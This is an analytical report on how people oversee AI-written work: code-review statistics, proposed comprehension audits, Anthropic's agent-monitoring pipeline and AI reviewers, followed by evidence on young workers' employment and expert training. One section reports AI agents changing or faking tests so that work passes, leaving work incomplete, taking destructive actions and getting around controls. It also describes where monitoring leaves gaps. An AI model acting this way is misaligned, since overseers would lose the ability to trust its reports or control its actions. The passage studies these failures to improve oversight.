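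In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) looked for similar changes in 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026.

People reviewed about 80% of the merged pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, roughly the same as in early 2024. For those with signs of AI use, the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This comparison counts every pull request equally, so a few very busy projects can dominate it. When Bodkin and colleagues weighted projects by their number of regular contributors, the gap disappeared. In February 2026, the review rates were 62% with AI and 80% without it before weighting, and 75% and 76% after. The gap therefore seems to come from some high-volume projects, and a typical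 project reviews AI-assisted changes about as often as others.

Reviewers seem to be giving each line of code less attention. By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Over the same period, the number of lines a typical regular contributor submitted each quarter rose from about 6,300 to about 17,700. Reviewers may be writing as many comments as before, as at the software company, but on much more code.

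Review was rarest for 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, usually with automated tools. People reviewed about half of such accounts' changes in early 2024 and 24% in March 2026. Part of this drop comes from new projects joining the data, and Bodkin and colleagues didn't check how much of these accounts' code AI wrote. They could detect AI only where a tool had left a trace, such as a line crediting Claude. Many of the changes they counted as made without AI probably involved it, so comparisons between changes made with and without AI are less reliable.

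### Examining people instead of code

A reviewer can approve a change without understanding it, and review statistics won't show that. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want AI companies to test understanding directly, using what they call comprehension audits. An independent auditor picks a piece of research or engineering, such as a change to how the company trains a model, and questions the people who directed the work and accepted the result, no matter how much of the work AI did.

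The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last 90 minutes. The contributors get little notice, so they can't cram, and they may use AI to find things in the code but not to answer questions. They have to explain in depth how they designed the system, how the software behaves and why they made their decisions. They also need a good working knowledge of the results. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because the field is still poor at that. Each important part must have at least one person in the room who can answer for it.

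In a fictional example that Claude helped write, a team fails an audit of its tool even though a person reviewed every pull request. The tool ranks experimental AI models and passes the best one to other teams. The team explains the design well, but its leader wrongly tells the auditor that the tool excludes runs that stop early. The code fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a broken run could win. Nobody knows whether this has happened.

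After a failure, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the work until the team has fixed the problem and shown that it understands the system. A unit that fails repeatedly loses permission to release anything and must withdraw affected releases.

Auditors need only a sample to find a widespread problem. If a share *f* of projects would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

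1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If a quarter of projects fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Reaching the same chance takes 90 audits if one in twenty fails. This is much less work than reading all the code, but each audit takes a lot of expert time. The trial that Bodkin and colleagues propose would take roughly 1,000 hours of auditors' work for about 22 audits, or about 45 hours per audit.

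No AI company has tried this yet. A pass also wouldn't show that the work was correct, because the audit tests only understanding. In a second fictional case, an engineer dismisses a strange result for a bad reason but passes after explaining exactly what they did. A company racing its competitors also has reasons to weaken any audit that can stop a release, especially if it chooses and pays the auditors.

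### What AI companies report about their own work

AI companies have the most AI-written code to check. Google says that AI generates 75% of its new code and that engineers approve it, and OpenAI says 80% of its code is AI-generated, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic also says that human review has become a bottleneck.

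Employees have responded partly by changing how they check. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August, interactive agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Employees there now spend time monitoring whole chains of agent work and building tools that show what the agents are doing. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". One remark can't show how common this is, but Selsam thinks researchers throughout the company are rapidly becoming more dependent on the models.

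In September, Anthropic proposed that AI companies publish regular figures on how much of their research AI does, how well they oversee their agents and how they divide their computing power (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). For August 2026, it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. This means Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the definition doesn't require that person to understand the work.

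Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any of the work measured. Anthropic based the figure on about 15,000 tasks taken from internal records. Claude investigated how staff did the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's share of the work. Modest rating errors wouldn't explain such large growth, but the exact percentage depends on Claude's judgement of its own role.

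IT之家 also describes how Anthropic monitors its agents. In August, software examined more than a billion agent decisions as they happened and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reads records of finished work and flags about 100,000 for closer inspection each week. People look at roughly the 50 most serious, so they won't see anything that the second system overlooks.

### When a computer can check the work

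Software can completely replace human review for some questions. The clearest case is formal verification, in which someone states precisely what property a program should have, and a computer checks every step of a proof that the program has it. Nobody needs to trust the proof's author, because the check fails if any step is wrong.

Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Proving the core of the seL4 operating system correct took 20 person-years. AI could take over much of that work by writing the proofs. A proof can show, for example, that a program won't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. No human reviewer could confirm this by reading the code, because there are far too many possible inputs.

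But the guarantee covers only the property somebody asked to have proved. In the example above, it doesn't extend to larger inputs or to other kinds of error. A badly chosen property can make a useless program look correct. Suppose an engineer wants a program that sorts a list of customers, and asks for proof that the output is in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass. To rule that out, the engineer also has to require that the output contain the same customers as the input.

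This changes the human work from review to direction, because an engineer has to decide which properties matter but doesn't have to read the code. Much office work can't benefit, though, because nobody can precisely define a sound market analysis or a kind letter to a grieving customer.

### When AI reviews AI

AI reviewers can check work that nobody can specify exactly, but they can't guarantee that it is correct. Anthropic has Claude review every proposed change to its code. When the company tested this review on the bugs behind past Claude.ai incidents, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of them.

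Human engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the result is a good argument for adding an AI reviewer but a much weaker one for removing the human reviewer. The test didn't include bugs that people caught, and Claude might have missed many of those. The catch rate also doesn't measure how often the AI reviewer objects to code that is fine.

The main difficulty is that an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI that did the work. Suppose AI makes a mistake in 5% of changes, and an AI reviewer catches 90% of mistakes. If it is equally good at catching all kinds, 0.5% of changes still contain a mistake after review. Now suppose half of the mistakes come from a misunderstanding that both systems share, so that the reviewer catches none of those and 90% of the others. Then 2.75% of changes contain a mistake after review, more than five times as many. Adding a second copy of the same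 reviewer lowers this only to about 2.5%. (These numbers are invented.)

Epoch AI found that models preferred their own work to better human work, and the Center for AI Safety's automated judge passed nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as people did. Using a different company's model as the reviewer should help, but models trained on similar data may still make similar mistakes. Tools that run the code or look up the original figures also help because they give the reviewer evidence beyond its own judgment.

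Bodkin and colleagues argue that companies shouldn't accept AI review as a substitute for human understanding until someone shows that it is adequate. Their caution is reasonable for systems that could do great harm. But nobody has shown that ordinary human review is adequate either, and people often miss errors even when they check. For a routine change to a website, a company should compare the mistakes that human and AI reviewers miss, and the AI may well do better.

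### Why some check is still necessary

AI agents sometimes cheat, so a company can't treat all their mistakes as accidents and just decide how many to tolerate. An agent that has to make a program pass its tests might change the tests instead of fixing the program. Bodkin and colleagues cite reports of AI systems that left work incomplete, faked tests, took destructive actions or got around the controls on them.

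Even rare cheating adds up when agents do a lot of work. At a hypothetical rate of one task in a hundred, a company that gave an agent 10,000 tasks would have 100 cases to find. Cheating is also harder to find than an ordinary mistake, because the agent may have made the work look successful. A company that checks only whether the tests pass could miss every case like those described above. To catch them, it would need to keep the tests where the agent can't change them, or have someone check how the agent reached its result.

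### What people still do

People can't read everything, so they have to choose what to check. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. They also suggest setting targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output. The main measure at the company they studied was merged pull requests, which reflected the gain in speed but not the loss of review.

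Writing specifications becomes more important when software does the checking. A person has to decide, for example, that a payment program must never charge a customer twice or that an agent must not access the customer database. As with AI chains, a small amount of human work can cover a large amount of output if the specifications are right.

People also need to sample work that the AI reviewer didn't flag. Checking only the most suspicious cases, as Anthropic's staff do with the 50 records a week, is a good way to find serious incidents among those the software has flagged, but it can't show how many the software missed. Adding even a small random sample of unflagged work would begin to show that.

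People at the software company still signed off on about two thirds of changes, most of them without comment. An engineer who signs off on formally verified code is mainly vouching for the choice of which properties to verify. If only AI has reviewed the code, the engineer is vouching for the review process, and has little basis for doing so without knowing how often it fails.

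## What has happened to employment and hiring

If direction and checking are becoming valuable work, employment and pay should hold steady or rise in the jobs where AI does much of the execution, especially for experienced staff. If oversight needs few people, employment in those jobs should fall, probably starting with juniors. People who expect slow change predict that tasks will shift but total employment will barely move. The fourth view, that people will be left with bad checking jobs, is harder to test with job counts because they don't measure job quality.

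Nobody can observe how many jobs there would be without AI, so economists compare jobs exposed to AI with a baseline, such as less exposed jobs, workplaces without AI or an earlier trend. Much of their disagreement comes from which baseline they choose.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed US evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month at a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do.

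They found no widespread job loss. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, though, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three.

The study's headline figure, a 19% gap, combines those last two numbers. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs in November 2022, there were 89 in June 2026. If their numbers had grown as fast as those of their peers in less exposed jobs, there would have been 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110. The number of young people in exposed jobs therefore fell by 11%, not by a fifth, and nearly half of the gap comes from growth in less exposed jobs. Measured the same way, the gap was 15% in July 2025.

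About 57% of workers aged 22 to 25 held the exposed jobs at the start, so the decline in those jobs reduced the group's employment by about 6%. Growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of that, and the group's total employment ended about 2% lower, while employment grew in every older age group.

The decline came from reduced hiring. The payroll records show that since 2022, departures of young workers have fallen at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones, but hiring in the most exposed jobs has fallen behind. Suppose a firm employs 100 young analysts, loses 40 each year and hires 40 replacements. If departures drop to 35 and hiring drops to 25, the firm ends the year with 90 analysts, even though fewer people left.

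### Where AI replaces tasks and where it helps

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used the Anthropic Economic Index to separate occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks from those where they mostly use it to complement their own work. They estimated how each kind of use relates to employment growth, holding the other kind and overall use constant. The table shows the percentage-point difference in employment growth for an occupation one standard deviation higher on each measure.

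| Age | More automation | More complementary use |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8 | +1.6 |
| 26–30 | −3.6 | +1.0 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | +1.4 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | +0.4 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | +2.4 |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | +1.5 |

Only the first two automation figures and the +2.4 are clearly different from zero. With newer Index data, which include businesses' automated traffic, the figure for automation at ages 22 to 25 is −8.4, and the gains from complementary use at ages 41 and over are clearly above zero.

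This is the study's most important result for the dispute about oversight, because it suggests that how people use AI matters more than whether they use it. It's also hard to explain without AI. High interest rates or a glut of graduates could reduce junior hiring in office jobs, but there is no obvious reason why either would reduce it most where people hand whole tasks to Claude.

This evidence supports only limited conclusions, however. Where AI use is complementary, employment is roughly flat for young workers, and the small gains go to older workers. Some of the use classified as automation may also include human review that the Index doesn't capture. Sigelman and colleagues found that the jobs most exposed to automation are also the most exposed to augmentation, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

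One possible explanation for the age pattern is that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, more easily than tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice. Entry-level employment has grown more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, and employment of mid-career and senior workers has grown faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. After controlling for education, the first relationship is no longer significant, but the second still is.

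### Reasons to doubt that AI caused the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings early indicators and don't claim that AI caused the gap they found. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, or adjust for remote work and for how sensitive an occupation is to interest rates. Their main doubts concern earlier trends, education and national surveys.

During the pandemic, young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. That gain had disappeared by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and relative employment then fell by roughly another 17 points. The end of the pandemic boom therefore explains less than half of the total decline.

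Education is a bigger problem, because adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the estimated difference between the most and least exposed fifths from 18 points to 9. In a second sample, the difference falls from 19 points to 6, and a difference of 6 could be chance. If schools and universities taught people less during the pandemic, employers might be avoiding recent graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, and the smaller estimates would be better. But if AI replaces what people learn at university, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The divergence also appears in occupations with few graduates, which suggests that education isn't the whole explanation.

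The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13 points in the payroll records and about 2 points, possibly zero, in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. In professional, information and financial services, the gap is similar in both sources, at 23 points in the payroll records and 21 in the survey. In education, health care and public administration, the payroll records show a gap of 7 points, while the survey shows young people's employment growing 25 points faster in the most exposed jobs. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain part of the difference. ADP's clients also tend to be large, so some young people may have found similar work at small firms outside the sample.

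The researchers' summary of the revised study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, adds that estimates accounting for each firm's overall hiring now depend more on how the analysis is set up. The 19% gap is therefore best read as a description of these firms, not an estimate for the whole country, though the case for a real decline in junior office jobs is fairly strong.

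### Evidence from unemployment and from other countries

*What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. These similar increases suggest that the labour market has weakened generally, with no extra harm to the most exposed jobs.

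Both Stanford results can be true, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample and even a large shortfall among them barely changes the total. Unemployment figures by occupation are also bad at detecting missing first jobs. US statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation they last worked in, so a graduate who has never had a job isn't in the comparison, and one who takes a café job counts as employed. The brief does report that unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, and that AI may be part of the reason.

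In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Danish researchers Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. Earnings and hours had changed no differently for chatbot users than for non-users, and the data rule out an average effect larger than 2%.

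They also found the same decline in early-career employment in exposed occupations as in the US, but it was no worse at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots. This is the best evidence against the simple explanation that firms adopt AI and then stop hiring juniors. The comparison is imperfect, because about 40% of workers had used chatbots at workplaces that did nothing to promote them. A firm might also cut junior hiring before it adopts AI, or because it is losing customers to a rival that has adopted it. The records also end before AI agents became common.

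In Sweden, by contrast, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations fell by 6.5% relative to less exposed occupations within the same employer. AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* reports this result from a study of the entire Swedish workforce up to June 2025. Because the comparison is within the same employer, the fall can't be explained by young people happening to work for struggling firms.

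*Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues published by the French central bank in October 2026, examined hiring on permanent contracts in France. Between November 2022 and March 2026, hires of 21- to 29-year-olds fell by 28% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that the gap narrows with age.

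Young French workers' contracts in exposed jobs also ended 23% less often than before, compared with 6% less often in the least exposed jobs. An occupation that used to hire 100 young people a year and lose 100 would now hire 72 and lose 77, a net loss of five. Young job seekers would find 28 fewer openings, but the headcount would hardly change. Bergeaud and colleagues also found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

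Canadian data look similar. *AI and the Job Market* (Lorica, 2026) cites Bank of Canada work in which the gap in job-finding rates between highly exposed and unexposed work widened sharply, while people left both kinds of work at similar rates. In South Korea, most of the fall in youth employment since 2022 has been in highly exposed industries, while employment of people in their 50s rose in many of the same sectors. Lorica does not attribute all of this to AI, because remote work, demographic change and a broader slowdown in white-collar hiring also affect the figures.

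### Why the studies disagree

Comparing current employment with its past trend can produce a much larger number than any of these. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which extended the 2005 to 2019 growth trend of US white-collar employment. On that trend there would now be about 33.4 million such jobs, 1.5 million more than the actual 31.9 million. The report's researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for part of the shortfall.

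| Source | Who it covers | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US, ages 22–25, to June 2026 | Less exposed occupations | Employment 19% lower |
| SIEPR | US, all ages, to 2026 | Less exposed occupations | Similar rise in unemployment |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Denmark, 11 exposed occupations, to December 2024 | People and workplaces not using chatbots | No average effect on pay or hours above 2% |
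| AlphaGalileo | Sweden, ages 22–25, to June 2025 | Less exposed occupations at the same employer | Employment 6.5% lower |
| Le Monde Informatique | France, ages 21–29, to March 2026 | Less exposed occupations | Permanent hires fell 21 points more |
| Irwin and Brown | US white-collar jobs, to 2026 | Trend from 2005 to 2019 | 1.5 million fewer jobs |

Age explains a lot of the disagreement between studies. Most studies of young people find a decline, while most studies covering all ages don't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find both a decline among young people and no overall decline in the same records.

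The choice of exposure score seems to matter less. SIEPR uses a score from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, while the main payroll results use one based on what GPT-4 could do. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five other measures, including the 2021 score, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth still fell by 10 to 13%.

The choice of comparison group matters more. Comparing exposed and unexposed jobs includes the effects of all other differences between, say, office work and construction. Comparing AI users with non-users avoids this problem but misses any effect that spreads beyond the users. Results for pay vary too. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found that US earnings rose in more exposed occupations, with little effect on unemployment, whereas base pay in the payroll records differed little by exposure.

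The studies' findings on total employment best fit the third view, and their findings on young people's hiring best fit the second. The studies can't settle which of the two is right about the future, because a slow adjustment through hiring would look the same so far whether it was the start of a large decline or went no further.

### Call centres

Call centres are a good test because AI can often answer routine questions alone. Global call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. Of the 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier, and the latest fall was the steepest.

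The decline in call centre employment began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, it used to grow in step with other office work, but after ChatGPT's release it stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. A general slump in office work would not produce that difference. However, the estimates come from Revelio Labs, which relies largely on online professional profiles, and call centre workers may be slow to update theirs.

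US figures are similar. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, gives 2,859,000 customer service representatives in 2023 and 2,753,000 in early 2026, a fall of 3.7%. Employers have to fill more than 750,000 vacancies a year to replace people who leave, so they could have produced the whole decline by leaving roughly one vacancy in 20 unfilled, without dismissing anyone. Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* reports that, compared with before the pandemic, advertised vacancies are about 10% lower in customer service but higher overall.

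Only 10.8% of call centre workers in middle-income countries who change jobs move up into technical support, software and data, or customer success, which means helping business clients get value from a product. Median pay rises by 7 to 13% in those moves. Half of those who change jobs go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. Some of these workers left by choice, so the figures don't measure the effect of losing a job to AI. Still, they give little support to the idea that people whose execution work disappears will generally move into better-paid oversight.

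The Philippines seems to contradict all this. Its outsourcing industry, which includes call centres, other office services and IT, employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Fortune cites Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, who points out that employment there rose every year from 2016 to 2025.

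Employment can grow in one country while it falls worldwide. In a hypothetical case, a bank closes a call centre with 1,000 staff in Ohio and opens one in Manila, where 600 people with AI tools handle the same calls. The Philippines gains 600 jobs, but the worldwide total falls by 400. A company that wants to cut costs may be attracted to both AI and cheap labour, though it's unclear how much of the Philippine growth comes from such moves.

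The growth may also be ending. Nearshore Americas, an outsourcing trade publication, reports that the Philippine industry's association has cut its 2028 forecast from 2.5 million jobs to between 1.85 and 2.14 million. At the lower end, employment would be below its 2025 level even though export revenue is still rising.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

In September 2025 Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said it had cut 4,000 customer service roles. "I need less heads," he said, according to Fortune. Salesforce sells AI agents for customer service, so the announcement also promoted its own product. It shows that a large company thought it could manage with fewer support staff. But it is unclear from the number of roles cut how many people lost their jobs, since some may have moved elsewhere in the company, or how well the AI handles the work.

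In 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 call centre jobs because a new voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The staff's union said that calls were in fact increasing. In August the bank admitted that it had been wrong to call the jobs redundant, apologised, and offered to keep the staff. The case is small, but unusual because an outside party had both the motive and the means to check the employer's claim.

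SIEPR notes that economists and industry leaders are sceptical of companies that blame AI for layoffs. Some of these companies want to free up cash to invest in AI, and others hired too many people during the pandemic. In those cases, AI is either a motive for the layoffs or only the stated reason, but it isn't doing the work of the people who left. Personnel managers say they see AI's effect more in merged roles and in vacancies that companies never open.

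AI may still be causing some layoffs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of unemployment claims in California that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs. But SIEPR cites research in which firms that bought AI for business use increased employment by 10% over two years. That figure doesn't show that AI creates jobs, because growing firms may be more likely to buy AI. It is still hard to reconcile with widespread replacement of workers at the firms that spend the most on AI.

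### Whether oversight jobs appear in the data

Oversight jobs are hard to count because official statistics have no category for them. The payroll study sorts job titles into a 2010 list of occupations, which has no entry for people who supervise AI agents. Even a new list would miss most of the work, because people do it under existing job titles. The supermarket's analyst spends ten of the sixteen hours each report takes directing and checking AI, but is still a data analyst. Counting job advertisements with "AI" in the title could overcount oversight jobs, because some may be for people who build the systems.

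In Danish surveys of tasks, about 8% of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks because of the technology at workplaces that did nothing to promote it, compared with about 17% at workplaces that did promote it. Some of these tasks were oversight, such as reviewing the quality of AI output or checking that it followed the rules. Others were drafting with AI or writing policies for its use. Some people who had never used a chatbot also had new tasks because of chatbots.

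The amount of work could still be small. If 17 out of 100 staff each spent two hours a week on a new task, the total would be 34 hours, less than one full-time job, and only part of it would be oversight. (The two hours are invented, and agents probably need more checking than the chatbots of 2024 did.) Oversight can therefore be widespread without creating many jobs, as when the senior lawyer takes over checking from a junior.

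If firms were hiring many experienced people to direct and check AI, employment of experienced workers should be growing faster in jobs more exposed to AI than elsewhere. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment grew by about 10% in the two most exposed groups of occupations, which is within the range for less exposed work. The employment gains where AI complements people are consistent with some extra demand for experienced staff, but they could equally come from AI making those staff more productive at their old tasks.

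If employers were competing for scarce overseers, they would have to offer more pay. Base pay rose slightly faster in exposed occupations for older workers starting new jobs, but more slowly for people who stayed with the same employer. These records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs, so they could miss a premium for the best overseers. In Denmark, the chatbot users who gained were those who changed occupation. They tended to move into better-paid work where chatbots were more useful, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but there were too few of them to raise the average.

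## Whether there will be enough people able to oversee AI

Most people who can judge AI's work today learned by doing that work. A senior lawyer can spot a bad contract summary because they spent years summarising contracts. But employers now hire fewer young people in the jobs most exposed to AI, and those they do hire can hand much of the routine work to it. If beginners learn to judge work by doing it, in ten or twenty years there may be too few people able to direct and check AI, however valuable those skills have become.

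### The Missing Junior Loop

Catalini and colleagues call this problem the "Missing Junior Loop". In their model, expertise *S* is a stock that grows as people learn and shrinks as old expertise is lost:

change in *S* = δ × *E*^γ × (*W* + σ*P*)^(1−γ) − *dS*

Here *E*, *W* and *P* are the time spent on education, routine work and simulated practice. The fidelity σ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the simulation substitutes for real work. A higher γ means theory matters more, δ is the speed of learning, and *d* is the rate at which expertise is lost.

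Because the model multiplies study by practice, neither works alone. Take a trainee who studies for 16 hours a week and does 25 hours of routine work, with γ at one half and δ at one. The trainee gains √(16 × 25) = 20 units of expertise a week. If AI leaves only four hours of that work, the gain drops to 8. Getting back to 20 through study alone would take 100 hours a week. In a simulator half as instructive as real work, it would take 42 hours of practice. (These numbers are invented.)

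The loop starts when AI becomes cheaper than a junior's wage and firms give it the routine work. Juniors then get less practice and fewer chances to see which details experts look at and which they ignore. Fewer juniors become experts, while the existing experts retire. In the model, experience lowers the cost of a check, so checking becomes more expensive while AI produces more to check.

All this could happen slowly, so a firm that stopped training people might notice little for years. If expertise declines by 3% a year and no new experts arrive, 74% is left after ten years, and a check costs about 35% more at the same wage.

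However, the equation's conclusion is largely built into its assumptions that people learn only through practice and that every hour of routine work is equally instructive. Fixing the numbering in a contract teaches a lawyer very little. If AI mainly takes over such tasks, juniors could learn faster than before.

### Why each firm may train too few people

Even if every firm needs experts, each has a reason to let others train them, because rivals can poach workers once a firm has taught them general skills. The economist Luis Garicano explains this in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, named after Gary Becker, who pointed out the risk of poaching. Firms used to get around this by earning money from trainees' work as they learned. For example, a US law firm could bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts.

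The table gives invented yearly figures for one trainee. The last column adds a subsidy like the one from Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme, which refunds firms up to 90% of wages when they provide certified training.

| | Before AI | With AI | With AI and a 90% refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee's pay | $70,000 | $70,000 | $7,000 |
| Senior staff's teaching time | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Value of trainee's work | $110,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
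| Firm's gain or loss | +$10,000 | −$70,000 | −$7,000 |

Before AI, the firm made a profit even if the trainee left after three years, but with AI it loses $210,000 over the same period. Training may still be worthwhile for the industry, for instance if it makes the worker $400,000 more productive over a career. But a rival that spent nothing on training can offer the worker a higher salary, so the firm can't recover its costs. The firm does better to hire people trained elsewhere, and if all firms do that, they will soon run out of trained people to hire.

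Trainees can't easily pay for their own training. Ide (2025) points out in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* that most beginners have no wealth, and that a lender can't repossess know-how if they fail to repay. Since wages can't go below zero, beginners can only compensate whoever trains them with their work. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), economist Luis Rayo of the Kellogg School of Management calls this work a currency that is now "vanishing".

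AI can also make training more valuable, because a fully trained person may produce far more with AI. Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, compare the two effects using an "expertise leverage ratio", the output of a fully trained person divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable for the firm as before AI. Below e, training gets shorter, and further progress in AI may make it unprofitable.

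A simplified version shows where e comes from. A trainee works unpaid, can leave at any time, and will produce *X* a year once trained. At a discount rate of *r*, a trainee with *t* years left will stay as long as they could earn no more than *X*/e^(*rt*) a year elsewhere with their present skills. So a firm that offers *T* years of training starts by teaching the trainee enough to produce *X*/e^(*rT*) a year, and teaches the rest gradually. Its total profit in today's money is *TX*/e^(*rT*).

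Longer training gives the firm more years of free work, but the trainee has to start with less skill. The firm's profit is highest when training lasts *T* = 1/*r* years, where *r* is the discount rate, and the trainee starts at 1/e, or about 37%, of full productivity. At a discount rate of 20%, training lasts five years. An AI that can do 30% of what an expert produces doesn't change this, because the trainee already starts above that level. If the AI can do 50%, a trainee below that level adds nothing, so training has to start at 50% and shortens to about three and a half years. The firm then gets less in return for passing on its knowledge.

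Ide's model adds a problem that could arise even if the number of junior jobs stays the same. Novices in the model learn from the expert they work with and reach that expert's level. Say one of the best lawyers in a city used to work with ten juniors and needs only six once AI can read documents. The other four still find jobs, but with weaker lawyers, so the next generation has 40% fewer people trained by the best.

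The reverse can also happen if AI halves the time that each case takes to supervise, since the same lawyer might then run twice as many cases with twelve juniors. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the first outcome better, but that evidence is mostly weaker employment among young workers and anecdotes about graduates joining smaller firms. Nobody has yet tracked which experts those graduates learn from.

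### Experts who teach AI their jobs

Catalini and colleagues think AI also erodes existing experts' advantage over it. When a tax adviser corrects an AI system's treatment of an unusual trust, the correction can become training data, and the next version may handle such trusts alone. They call this the "Codifier's Curse". Experts earn high fees because they can handle cases that AI can't, and each case they resolve and record leaves fewer such cases.

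An expert who foresees this still has little reason to refuse. Few experts know something that nobody else does, so if one turns down the money, another will probably take it and the AI will learn the same thing. They might be better off if they all refused, but thousands of strangers in different countries can't easily agree to that.

A market for this work already exists. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports a going rate of $100 an hour or more for specialists. InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) describes a Mercor advertisement that offered experienced financial advisers $90 to $150 an hour to check how an AI model builds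 a portfolio, assesses risk and plans retirement withdrawals.

These rates make the work sound better than it usually is. Four million dollars a day divided among 30,000 people is about $133 each, or less than an hour and a half of work at $100 an hour. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and people who do this alongside full-time jobs.

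The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes a content marketer it calls Katya, who had lost work to AI. After an AI interviewed her, she joined several hundred people writing questions that a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Nobody told her whose AI she was training. She liked the work and the pay, but Mercor paused the project two days after she started and then cancelled it.

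AI companies want these lists because they let a computer score work that normally takes professional judgement, such as deciding whether an advertisement is any good. The demand for them is good evidence that companies are trying to extract expertise, but not that they can extract all of it. For example, a financial adviser can more easily write down what a sound retirement plan contains than how to tell that a client is hiding a debt. The lists could also help people, since a junior adviser could learn from them.

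### What people learn when AI does the work

The most relevant experiment on learning is in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). Shen and Tamkin asked 52 developers to complete two programming tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. A randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant that was able to write the full solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI.

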